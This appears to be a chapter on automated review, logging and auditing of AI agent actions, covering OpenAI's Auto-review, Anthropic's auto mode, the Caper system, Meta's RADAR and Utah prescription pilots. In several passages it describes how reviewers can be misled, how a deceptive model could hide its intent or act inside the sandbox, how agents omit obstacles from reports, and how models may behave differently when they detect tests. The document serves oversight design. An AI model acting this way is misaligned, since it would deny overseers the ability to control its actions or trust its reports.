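*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates review by a second model with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of those and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so people had three decisions to make instead of 720.

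Those figures show how rarely the system interrupts anyone, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI tested accuracy separately, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewing model:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic cases of an agent overreaching | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% denied |
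| Harmful runs in the hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of test cases | At least one action denied in 96.1% |

The first result measures convenience more than accuracy. Users approved those requests, but they also approve dangerous ones, so the model may have been right to deny some of the 0.9% it denied. The third result falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues explain that most of these extra misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the model. The difference between 90.3% for Auto-review and 83% for auto mode doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because OpenAI wrote its overreach cases for the test, whereas Anthropic collected its own from real sessions.

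OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions because the main agent is trained to finish the task and may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. However, OpenAI's human and automated testers found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not review actions.

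The customer-service agent could avoid review without any bad intentions. Its sandbox has to permit the payment service, so a payout change doesn't cross the network boundary and trigger a review. Codex can also send calls to connected apps for review, but only if the app's labels or the administrator's settings require approval. A company that copied this design would have to mark payout changes as needing approval, or the changes would run unreviewed.

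The published rates may no longer describe the systems people now use. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, announced that GPT-5.4 would be removed from Codex on 31 August for people who sign in with ChatGPT. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review around the start of that month. Auto mode now uses Claude Sonnet 5 as its default reviewing model and has become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

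Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison before those changes. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against the July 2026 versions of both products. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no review.

Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. Auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks off. The test is good evidence that those models resisted these particular attacks, but weak evidence about how well auto mode works. It also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.

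### Comparing real sessions

Test cases can't measure how much harm occurs in ordinary use. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, which corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

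All of these sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and all had triggered Anthropic's safety monitoring. They aren't a random sample, which could distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and 24 in each contained serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if the monitoring also flagged dangerous attempts that auto mode had already blocked. If the monitoring missed a larger share of harmless manual sessions than of harmful ones, the manual figure would be too high.

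Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by grading a random sample of all sessions, and more of it by randomly assigning sessions to modes. The current comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but doesn't establish how much safer.

Without auto mode, many users would not have been reading requests carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely. For those users, even a reviewing model that misses 17% of overreaching actions is a large improvement. Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching to auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reads every request.

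### Judging a command by its effects

A reviewing model can judge a command sensibly and still be wrong, because the command's text may not reveal what it does. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes the usual command, "make clean && make". This normally deletes only the old build files, but a project's configuration can make it delete the source code and its history. A model that receives only the command's text can't tell which will happen.

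In October 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, introduced a system called Caper that runs the command before deciding. It works like this:

1. The software saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works, with network access off.
2. It runs the command there and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It condenses what happened into a short report, listing files changed, secrets read and connections attempted.
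4. A reviewing model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, the software restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroys a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a mistake.

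| How actions were approved | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | None |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewing model, with the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a report of each command's effects, the reviewing model could avoid harm only by also blocking most of the safe commands that were paired with dangerous ones. Predicting the effects reduced harm further, but the model still blocked about as many safe commands. Only observing the effects allowed it to stop the dangerous commands and approve nearly all the safe ones.

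Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an agent and a reviewing model from other companies, so 62.7% isn't the harm rate for the product Anthropic sells. But when they kept the same models and replaced only the approval step inside Claude Code with Caper, harm fell to 6.9%. The extra information therefore explains most of the gap. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, a broader set of 682 coding tasks, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval.

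Who receives the report, and when, also matters. An earlier system, YoloFS, shows the agent what its command changed and lets it undo the damage. On the same 102 tasks, the agent used this option in 66, and 35.3% of the 102 still ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval, since undoing a command can't recall a password the agent has already sent.

Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as its reviewing model took without the report. Its main limitation is that it can restore only its own isolated environment, so it can't take back a message sent to an outside service. It also covers only shell commands, and a program might behave differently when it runs again. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the system.

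A company's payment service could calculate the result of a proposed call before any money is sent, which would catch an agent that enters a refund of €4,000 instead of €40. For a change of payout account, the calculation would show that Friday's $1,200 payout would go to the new account. It wouldn't show whether that account belongs to the customer, which is the only thing the reviewer needs to find out.

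### Decisions that still go to a person

Repeated denials suggest a problem with either the agent or the reviewing model. Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

These limits matter because an agent that can keep trying may eventually succeed. If the reviewing model had an independent 17% chance of missing each harmful action, an agent that tried three different harmful actions would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting at least one through. After ten attempts, the chance would be 84%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a reviewing model that has misread the user's consent once may well misread it again.

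The limit is weaker when nobody is there to ask. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached it. According to the current manual, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent normally keeps working. This is more convenient for overnight jobs but gives a misdirected agent more chances to do harm. A company that runs agents unattended should at least set up an alert for when a run reaches the limit.

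Some actions go to a person without waiting for repeated denials. By default, Claude Code doesn't let the reviewing model decide on a command it recognises as deleting a critical location, such as the user's home folder. In a terminal, it asks the user and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes. Claude Code also refuses an action when the reviewing model returns no verdict, whereas HiveMQ by default lets an action proceed when nobody answers. In Codex, the user decides which apps an agent may operate on the computer, even with Auto-review on.

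When the reviewing model denies an action in Codex, the user can select that action and allow one retry. The permission covers only that exact action, and the reviewing model checks it again. It can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. These limits make it harder for a tired user to turn one exception into a standing permission.

Anthropic has been most consistent about high-stakes infrastructure. In March it wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review there, and it gave the same advice in August. Auto mode blocks production releases by default, but a user can clear that block with a sufficiently specific request, so the software doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined the change.

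One default rule has also loosened. In March, auto mode blocked agents from sending code directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that other developers build on. It now allows this but still checks the code for problems such as exposed passwords. Some companies automatically release whatever reaches the main branch, so for them the change removes a check just before release. They can restore it with a rule that always requires a person's approval. Anthropic warns that such a rule matches only the usual way of writing the command, so a company that needs a firm limit should also enforce it on the server that stores the code.

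For payout changes, the company has to decide whether the reviewing model filters what the payments team sees or acts as an additional check. If the team sees only the changes that the model flags, a model that catches 83% of fraud and a team that catches 90% of the fraud it sees will stop about 75%. If the team reviews every change and the model can also block any of them, fraud gets through only when both miss it, which would be 1.7% of the time if their errors were independent. Their errors probably aren't independent, since a good forgery may fool both. But a review costs $2 and a fraud costs $10,000, so the company has good reason to keep sending every payout change to the team.

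## What agent logs record and what they leave out

To find out whether the payments team and the reviewing model miss the same frauds, a company must record both decisions on every payout change and later add what happened to the money. Many logs contain much less. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment that used an automatic rule checker on existing agent logs, which rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The checker caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because it lacked the approvals and times needed to distinguish them from attacks.

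### One complete record

Suppose the impostor's request for a new payout account arrives on a Monday, and both the reviewing model and an employee let it through. With invented details, a complete record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Customer-service agent, version 12; responsible team: customer service |
| Person represented | Customer 30418, identity not verified |
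| Source of the request | Email from an address first seen on Sunday; untrusted |
| Tool and arguments | Change payout account, from one ending 4471 to one ending 9026 |
| Policy version | 3 November 2026 |
| Rule triggered | Payout changes need approval |
| Reviewing model | Allowed, 14:02:14 |
| Human reviewer and decision | Payments employee 7, approved |
| Time taken | Sent 14:02:15, opened 14:31:40, decided 14:31:52 |
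| Approval number | A-5530, used once |
| Result | Payment service changed the account, 14:31:53 |
| Later reversal | Wednesday 09:15: customer denied making the request; employee restored the old account; no money lost |
| Previous record | Its hash, a short code that software calculates from the contents |

Several of these fields come from a format that Shah and Kathrotia propose. In their design, the harness writes every record because the model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong.

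The policy version lets the company separate decisions made before a rule change from those made after it. The approval number prevents the harness from executing one approval several times, which it could otherwise do when an agent retries a step or resumes after a crash. A repeated €70 refund costs the company another €70, though repeating a payout change does no further harm.

The reversal comes two days after the approval. Nobody should edit the old record, so the software records the reversal in a new entry with the same approval number. If it doesn't, this fraud stays in the log as a successful approval.

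### What OpenAI records, and how it investigates alerts

OpenAI explains in its account of running Codex internally why ordinary security logs aren't enough. They mostly contain events such as a process starting, a file changing or a program trying to connect to a network. An investigator still has to work out what the user wanted and why the agent acted. Codex can export these events to help with that:

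- the start of a conversation, with the model and the sandbox and approval policy in force
- each request to the model, with its duration and any errors
- the model's streamed response, with the amount of text processed
- the user's prompt, reduced to its length by default
- each decision to approve or deny a tool call, and whether it came from a user or the configuration
- each tool result, with its duration, whether the call succeeded and a snippet of the output
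- the use of outside tool servers
- each network connection that the sandbox allowed or blocked.

In March 2026, *codex-otel*, the component that exports these events, also began to distinguish approvals by the automated reviewer from other approvals. Without that distinction, a company can't calculate an approval rate for its human reviewers.

When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about Codex, OpenAI has an AI triage agent examine the logs of the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions and any network blocks. The agent passes its analysis to the security team, who must decide whether the activity was expected, an honest mistake or something that needs escalation. OpenAI also uses the logs to see which tools its staff use and how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts.

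OpenAI doesn't report how often the triage agent is wrong. Its investigations also start with an alert. The payout change probably wouldn't trigger one, because the agent used a permitted tool in the normal way. The customer's complaint on Wednesday would be the first sign of trouble. The events listed in OpenAI's manual don't cover what happens after a tool returns its result, so the company itself would have to link the complaint to the trace.

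A tight sandbox can also stop logs from being collected. If Codex runs on an employee's computer with network access off, it can't send its records to the company's collection server unless an administrator permits that destination.

### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

Codex exports its events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Claude Code can too, according to Anthropic. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of *spans*, each describing one timed operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets common names for operations such as creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool, and for details such as the agent's ID and version. These names let a company search the logs of agents from different suppliers in the same way.

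These conventions still have the status "Development". In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository so that the group responsible could change them without waiting for the main release cycle (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). The new repository had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026), and Datadog's monthly summaries up to October don't mention one. OpenTelemetry also tells existing tools not to switch to newer names by default. Two agents in the same company may therefore use different names for the same event, so the company should store the version of the conventions with its logs.

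A convention produces no records until someone builds it into the software. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this work takes substantial engineering time for each new framework. The project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

A gateway avoids some of that effort. *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*, from the data company Snowflake, describes one that logs each tool call passing through it, including the identity used and whether the call finished, failed or broke a policy. The gateway can't log calls that bypass it.

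Shah and Kathrotia compared their own log format with OpenTelemetry's agent spans and found that the spans lack several of its fields, including how many times an approval has run and how far to trust the source of an input. They tested both on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault. Analysis of the OpenTelemetry spans detected 23.3% of the faults and raised false alarms in 35.0% of the harmless runs. Analysis of records in their own format detected 98.3% and raised no false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their format was designed to expose, so a company shouldn't expect 98.3% in practice. But the comparison shows that later analysis often can't make up for a missing field.

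### Five measures

A company can calculate five useful measures from these records. The figures here are invented and cover one month of refunds:

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per task | approval requests / tasks | 1,200 / 8,000 = 0.15 |
| Approval rate | approved requests / answered requests | 1,164 / 1,200 = 97% |
| Override rate | (rejected + edited requests) / answered requests | (36 + 24) / 1,200 = 5% |
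| Decision time | median of (time decided − time opened) | 9 seconds |
| Harm among unreviewed actions | harmful actions in a random sample / sample size | 3 / 300 = 1% |

The approval and override rates add up to more than 100% because 24 refunds that reviewers corrected and then approved count toward both. The company should count requests that expire without an answer separately. If a reviewing model makes some of the decisions, the company should also calculate the share of the model's decisions that people reverse when they check them.

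Decision time starts when the reviewer opens the request, so it excludes time spent in the queue, which may be an hour. It is only an upper limit on reading time, because the reviewer may have been doing something else while the request was open. The median is a better summary than the average, because one request left open over lunch can distort the average.

The sample in the last row comes from 6,000 refunds that ran without review. If 1% of the sample was wrong, the best estimate is 60 wrong refunds in the month, but Wilson's formula gives a 95% range of about 20 to 170. If the auditors had found no wrong refunds in a sample of *n*, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1% for a sample of 300. The company has to choose the sample at random, because auditing only refunds that led to complaints would miss overpayments that customers didn't report.

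Discarding records to save storage can undermine these measures. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends keeping a random 10% of the data for routine monitoring. That is enough to estimate response times, but a company that applied it to payout changes would lose about nine in ten of its fraud records. It would also save very little storage. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so 8,000 cases with ten records each would need about 42 megabytes. Screenshots and full conversations take far more space, but records of approvals, refusals and changes to data are small enough to keep in full.

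### Actions with no reliable verdict

Nobody has judged the safety of most actions, including those that Codex takes inside its sandbox. The log may show that such an action succeeded, but this means only that the tool ran without an error, which can happen even when an agent refunds the wrong customer. Random audits are the main way to estimate how many of these actions did harm.

An approval doesn't prove that an action was safe, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they reviewed. A company whose agent handles refunds needs evidence from outside the approval process, such as complaints, bank disputes and audits. This evidence can take weeks to arrive, so the most recent month nearly always looks safer than it was. The company could wait, say, 60 days before counting a refund as harmless.

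Refusals are harder to learn from, because nobody sees what the blocked action would have done. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Outcomes are known only for the cases a decision-maker let through, and those weren't chosen at random. Courts have the same difficulty with bail, since nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a hearing if released.

The effect on the detection rate can be large. Suppose an audit of the 1,164 approved refunds finds 4 frauds. The log doesn't record how many of the 36 rejected requests were fraudulent, so *d* could be anywhere from zero to 90%. It is 90% if all 36 were fraudulent, because the reviewers then stopped 36 of 40 frauds, and zero if none was, because they stopped none of the 4.

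The company can narrow this down by investigating the refusals. If it contacts the 36 customers through the details on file and finds 27 frauds and 9 genuine requests, *d* is 27/31, or 87%, and the false positive rate is 9/1,169, or about 0.8%. If an investigation is inconclusive, the company could approve a small random share of low-value refunds and track the outcomes, with a cap on the cost. It should never do this with payout changes, but a phone call to the customer usually settles those cases without risking any money. Planted requests avoid the problem because the company already knows which ones a reviewer should refuse.

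### The agent's own account

An agent's explanation of its actions is weak evidence of what it relied on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes a trace from its *provenance*, the relations between the items in it. Software can record some relations directly, such as which tool produced which output. People or models have to infer others afterwards. The survey ranks the agent's own reports of these relations as the least reliable, since a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on stored information it never mentions.

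In the payout case, the harness can record that the model received the impostor's email before proposing the change. The company would have to rerun the case without the email to show that it caused the proposal.

An agent's final report may omit obstacles. The agent might say it resolved a complaint without mentioning that it never checked the order because the delivery system was down. The trace would still show the failed lookup, so an auditor should compare the report with the tool results.

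Some failures leave no event in the log. If the agent should have sent a confirmation to the customer's old email address and didn't, a list of its actions contains nothing unusual. Shah and Kathrotia cite a coding-safety benchmark in which agents failed to carry out duties more often than they took forbidden actions. They therefore recommend recording which duties apply at each step. They also recommend recording any restrictions the user has set, both before and after the software shortens a long conversation. In one set of tests, the shortened versions kept only 17% of those restrictions on average.

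A model that detects a test may behave more carefully than it does with real customers, so the company should keep test traces out of its monthly figures. It should also check whether the agent makes the same kinds of call in tests as in ordinary work.

### Following a task across several agents

Suppose the company has one agent read customers' emails and another handle payments. The payments agent's log shows only a request from the email agent to change customer 30418's account. The impostor's email that prompted the request is in the email agent's log.

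To connect their logs, both agents need to use the same trace number. The handover record should also include the task, the permissions passed on and the source of the information, so that the request still counts as untrusted when it reaches the payments agent. Wang's article on the OpenTelemetry conventions describes draft rules for passing a trace's identity through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, but not every tool follows them.

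Even with a connected trace, it can be hard to find the step that caused a failure. On Who&When, a benchmark of failures in systems with several agents, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. In Shah and Kathrotia's own test, their full records led to the right step in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a more basic limit, which is that a log can show that one agent sent a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

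### Protecting the record from changes

An agent that can edit its own log could hide a mistake, and so could an employee. One protection is a *hash chain*. Software calculates the hash of record *i* from its contents and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(recordᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

If someone alters a logged approval, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. SAFR's audit log has to reveal tampering in a similar way. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, producing a record, including its hash and routine checks, took a median of 12.5 to 82 millionths of a second, depending on the type of record.

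Such protection seems to be uncommon. Wang and colleagues found no mention of it in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they compared, but Shah and Kathrotia cite two systems that have it.

An administrator who controls the whole log store can defeat a hash chain by altering a record and recalculating every later hash. To guard against this, the company can regularly send the latest hash to an outside auditor, or keep the log in storage that blocks changes for a fixed period. Neither method captures actions that the agent takes through a route nobody logs.

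The hash chain also preserves false entries, such as when the impostor's email contains the words "identity verified by the payments team" and the harness copies them into the identity field. In the experiment with existing logs, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by matching each tool result to the call that produced it, instead of trusting the result's text.

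### The privacy cost

The most useful records are often the most sensitive. In its manual, OpenAI advises companies to leave prompt text out of exported logs unless their policy explicitly permits storing it, and to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive too. OpenAI's published configuration for its own staff has prompt logging on, and the triage agent reads the original requests. Deciding whether to log prompts is harder for a customer-service company because its prompts contain customers' addresses, complaints and bank details.

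Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping identifiers in the log as *keyed hashes*, which depend on a secret key as well as the data. The company could then see that twelve customers had supposedly asked for payments to the same new account, without showing the account number to everyone who reads the log. An ordinary hash would protect the number poorly, since anyone could hash every possible account number and look for a match.

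The full text can go into a separate encrypted store that only a few people can open. The company can then also delete a customer's messages on schedule without breaking the hash chain. But once the text is gone, nobody can check what the reviewer saw, so the company should keep it at least until the 60-day wait for complaints ends.

Decision times are also personal data about employees. If managers use them to rank reviewers, people may leave requests open longer just to look careful, which would make the measure useless.

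## Raising and lowering thresholds from the data

In the customer-service example, employees approved all 600 requests for refunds between €50 and €80 in one month, most of them within seconds. With a complete log and an audit, the company can decide whether to raise the limit to €80.

### One change to the refund limit

The company first chooses a class of actions that carry similar risk, such as refunds of €50 to €80 to the card that paid for the order. "All refunds" is too broad, because it mixes refunds to that card with refunds to a new account.

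Next, the company estimates what share of these refunds are wrong. Suppose auditors check a random 200 of the 600 after the 60-day wait for complaints and find one that the company shouldn't have paid. The best estimate of the error rate is 0.5%, and the 95% upper bound is about 2.4%. Employees refused none of the requests, so the sample represents everything the agent proposed. If they had refused some, the company would have to investigate those too, because the approved refunds alone would make the agent look safer than it is.

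The company compares the estimate with the threshold from the cost formula. If a review costs €2 and stops 90% of wrong refunds, reviewing an €80 refund is worthwhile only when more than 2.8% of such refunds are wrong. The upper bound is below 2.8%, so the data supports a higher limit. If even the lower bound were above 2.8%, the company should keep the reviews and consider lowering the limit. If 2.8% fell between the two bounds, it should leave the limit alone and audit more refunds. If the company used only the best estimate, chance variation would keep moving the limit up and down.

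An audit of past refunds can't show how fraudsters will respond to a new limit, so the company should test it on some customers. It could randomly assign half its customers to the €80 limit and leave the rest at €50. Assigning by customer rather than by refund prevents someone from repeating a request until it gets the higher limit.

Before the trial starts, the company should write down what would end it. With 300 of these refunds a month in each group, it might reverse the change if auditors find nine or more wrong ones (3%) in the trial group. It might also do so if the share of requests between €70 and €80 doubles, which could mean that fraudsters have discovered the limit. The company should also measure the benefits, such as the hours reviewers save and how much sooner customers get their money.

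A trial of this size can detect only large changes. One month would probably reveal a jump in wrong refunds from 1% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the company would need about 2,300 refunds in each group, which would take nearly eight months.

If the results are acceptable, the company extends the limit to everyone and keeps auditing a random share, because otherwise it would have no data for the next revision. If they aren't, it restores the previous version of the policy.

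OpenAI can run such trials on Codex. Its managed settings let it keep a common baseline while testing different configurations by team, user group or environment, and it can use its logs to find where the rollout needs tuning. But comparing teams gives weaker evidence than assigning people at random, because a team that works on live databases will see dangerous commands more often, whatever its settings.

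### How many clean actions are enough

The 3/*n* bound for an audit that finds no harm comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is *p* and the actions are independent, the chance of finding nothing in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

For payout changes, asking the good reviewer is worthwhile when more than 0.022% of the changes are fraudulent. To show that the rate is lower, the company needs about 13,500 changes with no fraud (3/0.000222).

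This assumes that the auditors recognise every harmful action. If they recognise only a share *q*, the bound rises to 3/(*qn*). With *q* at 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the company would need about 99,000 clean changes. Finding even one or two frauds raises the requirement further:

| Frauds found | Upper bound | Changes needed if auditors recognise every fraud | Changes needed if they recognise 13.6% |
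|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/(*qn*) | 13,500 | 99,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/(*qn*) | 21,300 | 157,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/(*qn*) | 28,300 | 208,000 |

A company with 500 payout changes a month would need 27 months to collect 13,500 and more than 16 years to collect 99,000. Most companies will therefore never have enough evidence to stop reviewing payout changes. Small refunds need much less evidence. For a €50 refund, the threshold is 4.4%, so 68 clean refunds are enough.

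The auditors' detection rate depends on the kind of harm. Customers nearly always complain eventually if their payment goes to a thief, so complaints reveal most payout fraud. But a customer who receives €20 too much may never mention it, and only a careful audit will find the mistake.

Frauds that the payments team refused also count as harmful, because the threshold applies to what the agent proposes. If the team stops nine frauds in ten, the approved changes contain only about a tenth of the fraud that would get through without review. A log with 13,500 clean approvals and 20 refused frauds therefore supports keeping the team's review.

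### Meta's RADAR

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta loosened a threshold on a much larger scale. The company's RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) checks proposed code changes and *lands* the safest ones (adds them to the company's shared code) without a person reading them. Meta built it because code was arriving faster than people could review it. In one year the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of the increase.

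RADAR reviews changes from engineers, who may have used AI, from programs that make the same mechanical edit in many files, and from RACER, Meta's coding agent. RACER works from *runbooks*, prompts written in advance for tasks such as removing unused code. Adams and colleagues don't report how many changes came from each source.

A machine-learning model scores how likely each change is to cause a *production incident*, a failure in a live service. With the cut-off at the 25th percentile, only the lowest-risk quarter of changes can qualify for automatic landing. These changes usually also have to pass fixed rules and a reviewing model. The reviewing model must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as added tests or corrected comments, with at least 8 out of 10 confidence.

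The cut-off depends on who or what wrote the code. By default it is the 5th percentile for engineers. In the parts of Meta that have adopted looser settings, it is the 20th for most AI-written changes and the 50th for runbooks with a strong safety record. A runbook can land changes automatically only if it has had no incidents, few reverts (changes that someone later undid) and few rejections by human reviewers in the last 60 days.

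Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which affects how quickly evidence accumulates. At 10 changes a day, a runbook makes at most 600 in 60 days, so even with no incidents, its true incident rate could be as high as 0.5%. At 2,000 a day, that upper bound falls to 0.0025%.

Meta relaxed RADAR's cut-off from the 25th percentile to the 50th. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate, so the size of the gain is unknown. Altogether, RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Reverts were one third as common among these changes as among others, and production incidents were one fiftieth as common.

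RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble whoever reviews them, so those ratios don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the ones that cause incidents. In that example, the flagged changes have 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest, even if all changes are reviewed the same way.

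The ratios also can't show whether relaxing the cut-off did harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safest quarter of changes causes 1 incident per 100,000, the next quarter causes 5, and changes outside RADAR cause 150. Before the relaxation, RADAR's rate would be 1/150 of the outside rate. Adding the next quarter would triple RADAR's rate to 3 per 100,000, but Meta could still report that it was 1/50 of the outside rate.

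Adams and colleagues divide reverts and incidents by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't land. If every revert and incident came from the 331,720 changes it did land, the revert rate for those changes would be about 54% of the rate elsewhere, and the incident rate would be about 1/31. Both would still be lower than elsewhere, but the difference in reverts would be much smaller than reported.

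A better test would send a random half of the changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles to human reviewers. If both halves caused similar numbers of incidents, the reviews would be preventing few of them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't causal and that other rules or models may have changed at the same time. Their conclusion that the relaxation came "without degrading safety" is therefore stronger than their data support.

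The time saving is also hard to interpret. They report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%" compared with human review, but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took over four times as long.

The way Meta carried out the rollout is more convincing than its results. AI-written changes land after a delay in which a person can reject them, and Meta can pause any use that causes an incident. Each organisation within Meta can set its own risk-score cut-off. One has loosened its cut-off for software-written changes so far that the score no longer filters them, and only the other checks remain.

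### From checking every case to checking a sample

A company can also loosen a threshold by changing when people check the same actions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering patients in Utah acne prescriptions that an AI selects from face scans and a medical history. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must check each prescription in advance for the pilot's first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes to another 400 on its own, and a physician reviews those cases weekly. After that, the physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10%.

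Nolla has to meet two conditions to advance a stage, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The AI's prescriptions must agree with the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time. It must also miss no "hard stops", cases it has to pass to a physician immediately because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

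The state set stricter conditions for Legion Health, whose AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains:

| | Nolla Health | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews each case before it goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 requests |
| Physician reviews cases afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Physician reviews a sample | At least 10%, monthly | Random sample, monthly |
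| Agreement needed to advance | At least 95% | Over 98%, then over 99% |

Nolla's stages are short given the evidence they need to produce. If the AI agrees with physicians in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The rule on hard stops is stricter, but its value depends on how many patients should trigger one. If only five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, an AI that catches all five could still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run.

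Monthly sampling can also miss rare mistakes. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are harmful, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including any of them. Utah can accept this risk more easily for Nolla because the pilot covers only eight creams, gels and similar treatments, but the same schedule would be reckless for insulin.

A third company, Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions under a Utah agreement in October 2025. Originally, it could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is a good correction because 250 prescriptions spread over Doctronic's initial list of 191 drugs would have averaged fewer than two per drug, and a few common drugs could have supplied nearly all the evidence.

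Seven months into its Utah pilot, Doctronic was still in the first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the AI declined to renew, physicians considered 31% of its decisions overly cautious. A co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more.

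That could help patients, but tuning the AI changes what the pilot is testing. A version that declines less often will approve some cases that the earlier version sent to a physician, and the 91% agreement rate doesn't cover those. Doctronic would need a new batch of fully reviewed cases before moving on.

An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, however serious it is. In its early update on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic also grades disagreements by medical risk. All the reported cases ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The customer-service company could similarly record how much each wrong refund cost.

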